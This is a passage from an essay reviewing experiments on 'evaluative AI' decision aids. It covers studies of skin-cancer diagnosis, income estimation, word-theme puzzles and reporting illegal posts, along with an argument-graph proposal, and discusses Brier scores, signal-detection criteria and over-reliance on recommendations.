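In August 2025, Le and colleagues posted a longer version of the paper, *From Evidence to Decision*, with a dermatologist among the authors. It adds an experiment on skin cancer with EvaSKan, their tool that weighs concepts in images.

The online supplement, *Domain 2*, describes the study design. Each participant first answers questions about their experience with skin cancer and with AI. They then assess eight images with an interface that recommends a diagnosis and eight with one that shows evidence for whichever diagnosis they select. For every image, they rate the likelihood of seven diagnoses from 0 to 100. Afterwards they compare the interfaces on a scale from −5 to 5. An interviewer also asks them, among other things, whether they looked at the weights or at the highlighted parts of the image. The supplement contains no results.

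This design addresses some criticisms of the house-price study. It has seven hypotheses instead of three, and each person uses both interfaces, so differences in skill between groups cannot explain the outcome. The question about the weights is especially useful, because a doctor might ignore the numbers and still benefit from the pictures. But the design again compares two whole interfaces, so it cannot isolate the measure's contribution.

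The list of concepts has two familiar problems. Three of the seven are kinds of irregular pigmentation, and two of these have the same name, so adding their weights may count some evidence more than once. Another is "Lines (Hair)", which the researchers themselves say a clinician should ignore.

### A null result

Jaroslaw Kornowicz of Paderborn University reported a much less favourable result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024). Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each individual, such as age, education and part-time work. To raise the stakes, accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6.

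One group had no help, and the other four saw different combinations of a recommended probability and evidence for and against a high income. The evaluative AI group saw no recommendation and had to press buttons to see the evidence. The Brier score is the usual one for two outcomes, in which an estimate of 50 per cent for everyone scores 0.25.

| | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
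| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but the groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.154). All three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the groups without it, though they did not report a heavier mental load. Only 63 per cent of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence on both sides for all four individuals.

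Kornowicz trained a logistic regression and used its SHAP scores instead of weights of evidence, showing positive scores as evidence for a high income and negative scores as evidence against. SHAP scores can have the opposite sign from weights of evidence when one class is rare, as in a clinic where few patients have flu. The difference was probably smaller here, because splitting incomes at the median tends to produce two classes of similar size, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the result.

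The number of classes probably mattered more. With two hypotheses, every piece of evidence for one counts equally against the other, so listing the arguments for both adds no information to a list for one. The people judging houses could compare three different sets of weights, while those judging incomes had only one set, divided into two columns. Kornowicz recommends testing more than two classes.

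There was also little room for improvement. The logistic regression scored 0.178 on the individuals in the experiment, a little better than the 0.200 of people without help, and 44 per cent of those people did better than the model. With only four estimates per person, individual scores depended heavily on luck. The study could easily have missed an improvement as large as the one for house prices (about a third of a standard deviation), though its averages show no sign of one.

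Before the main experiment, Kornowicz found that people did not understand bar charts like those in the house-price study very well, and so added descriptions written by a language model. Even with these descriptions, people engaged with the evidence only superficially. When they described how they had decided, 92 per cent of those without help mentioned at least one characteristic of the individuals, compared with 51 to 66 per cent in the other groups. Kornowicz suggests that people may have left part of the thinking to the program, whether or not it gave a recommendation.

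### Thresholds for evidence

Two experiments from 2026 tested evaluative AI without showing numerical weights. One measured how much evidence people demand before they accept a hypothesis.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. The sets contained misleading words, and the AI's recommendations were right 70 per cent of the time. Three groups saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fourth group explored the evidence without a recommendation, and a fifth had no help.

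Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, but the three with recommendations were more likely to say that a theme was present than the group without one, so they made a different mix of errors. People without a recommendation took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two situations apart (the sensitivity, d′) from the point at which they say yes (the criterion, c). They calculated both from the hit rate H, which is how often people recognized a theme that was there, and the false alarm rate F, which is how often they accepted one that was not. Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve:

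d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −[Z(H) + Z(F)] / 2

In the standard version of the theory, a person's impressions follow two normal distributions with a variance of 1 and means that are d′ apart. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between the means. This is the same situation as the temperatures of patients with and without flu, so the same formula applies. It gives a weight of evidence of d′ × c at the criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes.

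The baseline criterion was 1.16. Recommendations alone lowered it by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34, so the explanations seem to have made people less demanding. With both, someone with a sensitivity of 1 would require a weight of 0.82 instead of 1.16, and would therefore accept a theme at a likelihood ratio of 2.3 instead of 3.2.

With evidence but no recommendation, the criterion was 0.09 lower than with no help, a difference that was not significant. Benk and Miller conclude that exploring evidence does not change people's criterion, but a smaller shift is also possible. A lower criterion is also not always worse. People in this experiment missed many themes at first, and a doctor with such a strict criterion in a cancer clinic would miss many cancers.

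*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) studied 450 people who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. Each had to name the provision of German criminal law that a post violated. One group had no help, another saw one suggested provision and a reason for it, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.

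When the AI was wrong, people given arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than people given a single suggestion. Their mistakes also tended to be legally closer to the right answer. The advantage was clearest when the AI's error was a closely related provision or one that was too broad. People given a single suggestion decided faster when the AI was right, but they justified their reports no better than people without help, and sometimes worse.

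These results agree with the lower over-reliance in the house-price study, in a task where choosing among hypotheses is harder. They also share one of its limitations, because each person with AI help judged two illegal posts and the AI was wrong about one of them. The arguments had no weights, so lists of arguments for and against may help even without numbers.

### An argument graph

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to calculate the evidence, replacing the list of weights with a graph of arguments that the user can challenge.

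Each piece of evidence and each hypothesis is an argument with an initial weight between 0 and 1, which may represent its importance or how confident someone is that it is true. Links, also weighted between 0 and 1, show which arguments support or attack which others. The program works through the graph, raising each argument's strength based on its supporters and lowering it based on its attackers, then ranks the hypotheses by strength.

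In their medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and the diagnoses support or attack treatments. With every initial weight at 0.5 and every link at 1, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both have a strength of 0.40, and a bronchodilator has 0.31. A doctor who thinks a cough is weak evidence of asthma can reduce the weight of that link, and the ranking changes. The doctor can also add an argument or change an initial weight. The factor γ allows much less, since it only scales the evidence already on the list.

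Yin and colleagues think the main advantage over weight of evidence is a structure in which hypotheses can affect other hypotheses and evidence can bear on other evidence. This is a fair criticism of a naive Bayes display but a less convincing one of the measure itself, because Bayesian networks also represent such chains, and researchers were drawing weights of evidence along them in 1997.

They also list principles that a ranking should satisfy. One, monotonicity, requires that additional evidence in favour of a hypothesis never lower its rank. Correct probabilities can violate this when the evidence overlaps. With the two thermometers, the forehead reading favoured flu on its own but counted slightly against it once the ear reading was known. A graph in which the forehead reading always supports flu would be wrong for this patient. Someone would have to change the support to an attack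 whenever the ear reading is high.

The ranking may also partly bring back the recommendations that evaluative AI was supposed to remove. Yin and colleagues say that it expresses the system's preferences and is not a final decision, but users may well treat the top-ranked treatment as a recommendation. Yin and colleagues have not tested the proposal with users. An experiment like Benk and Miller's could measure whether a ranked list lowers people's threshold for evidence.

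The numbers in the graph also differ from weights of evidence in how they can be checked. Two doctors who disagree about the weight of a fever can count how many patients with and without flu have one, but they can't settle whether the link from cough to asthma should be 0.4 or 0.7 by counting patients unless someone first defines what that number measures.
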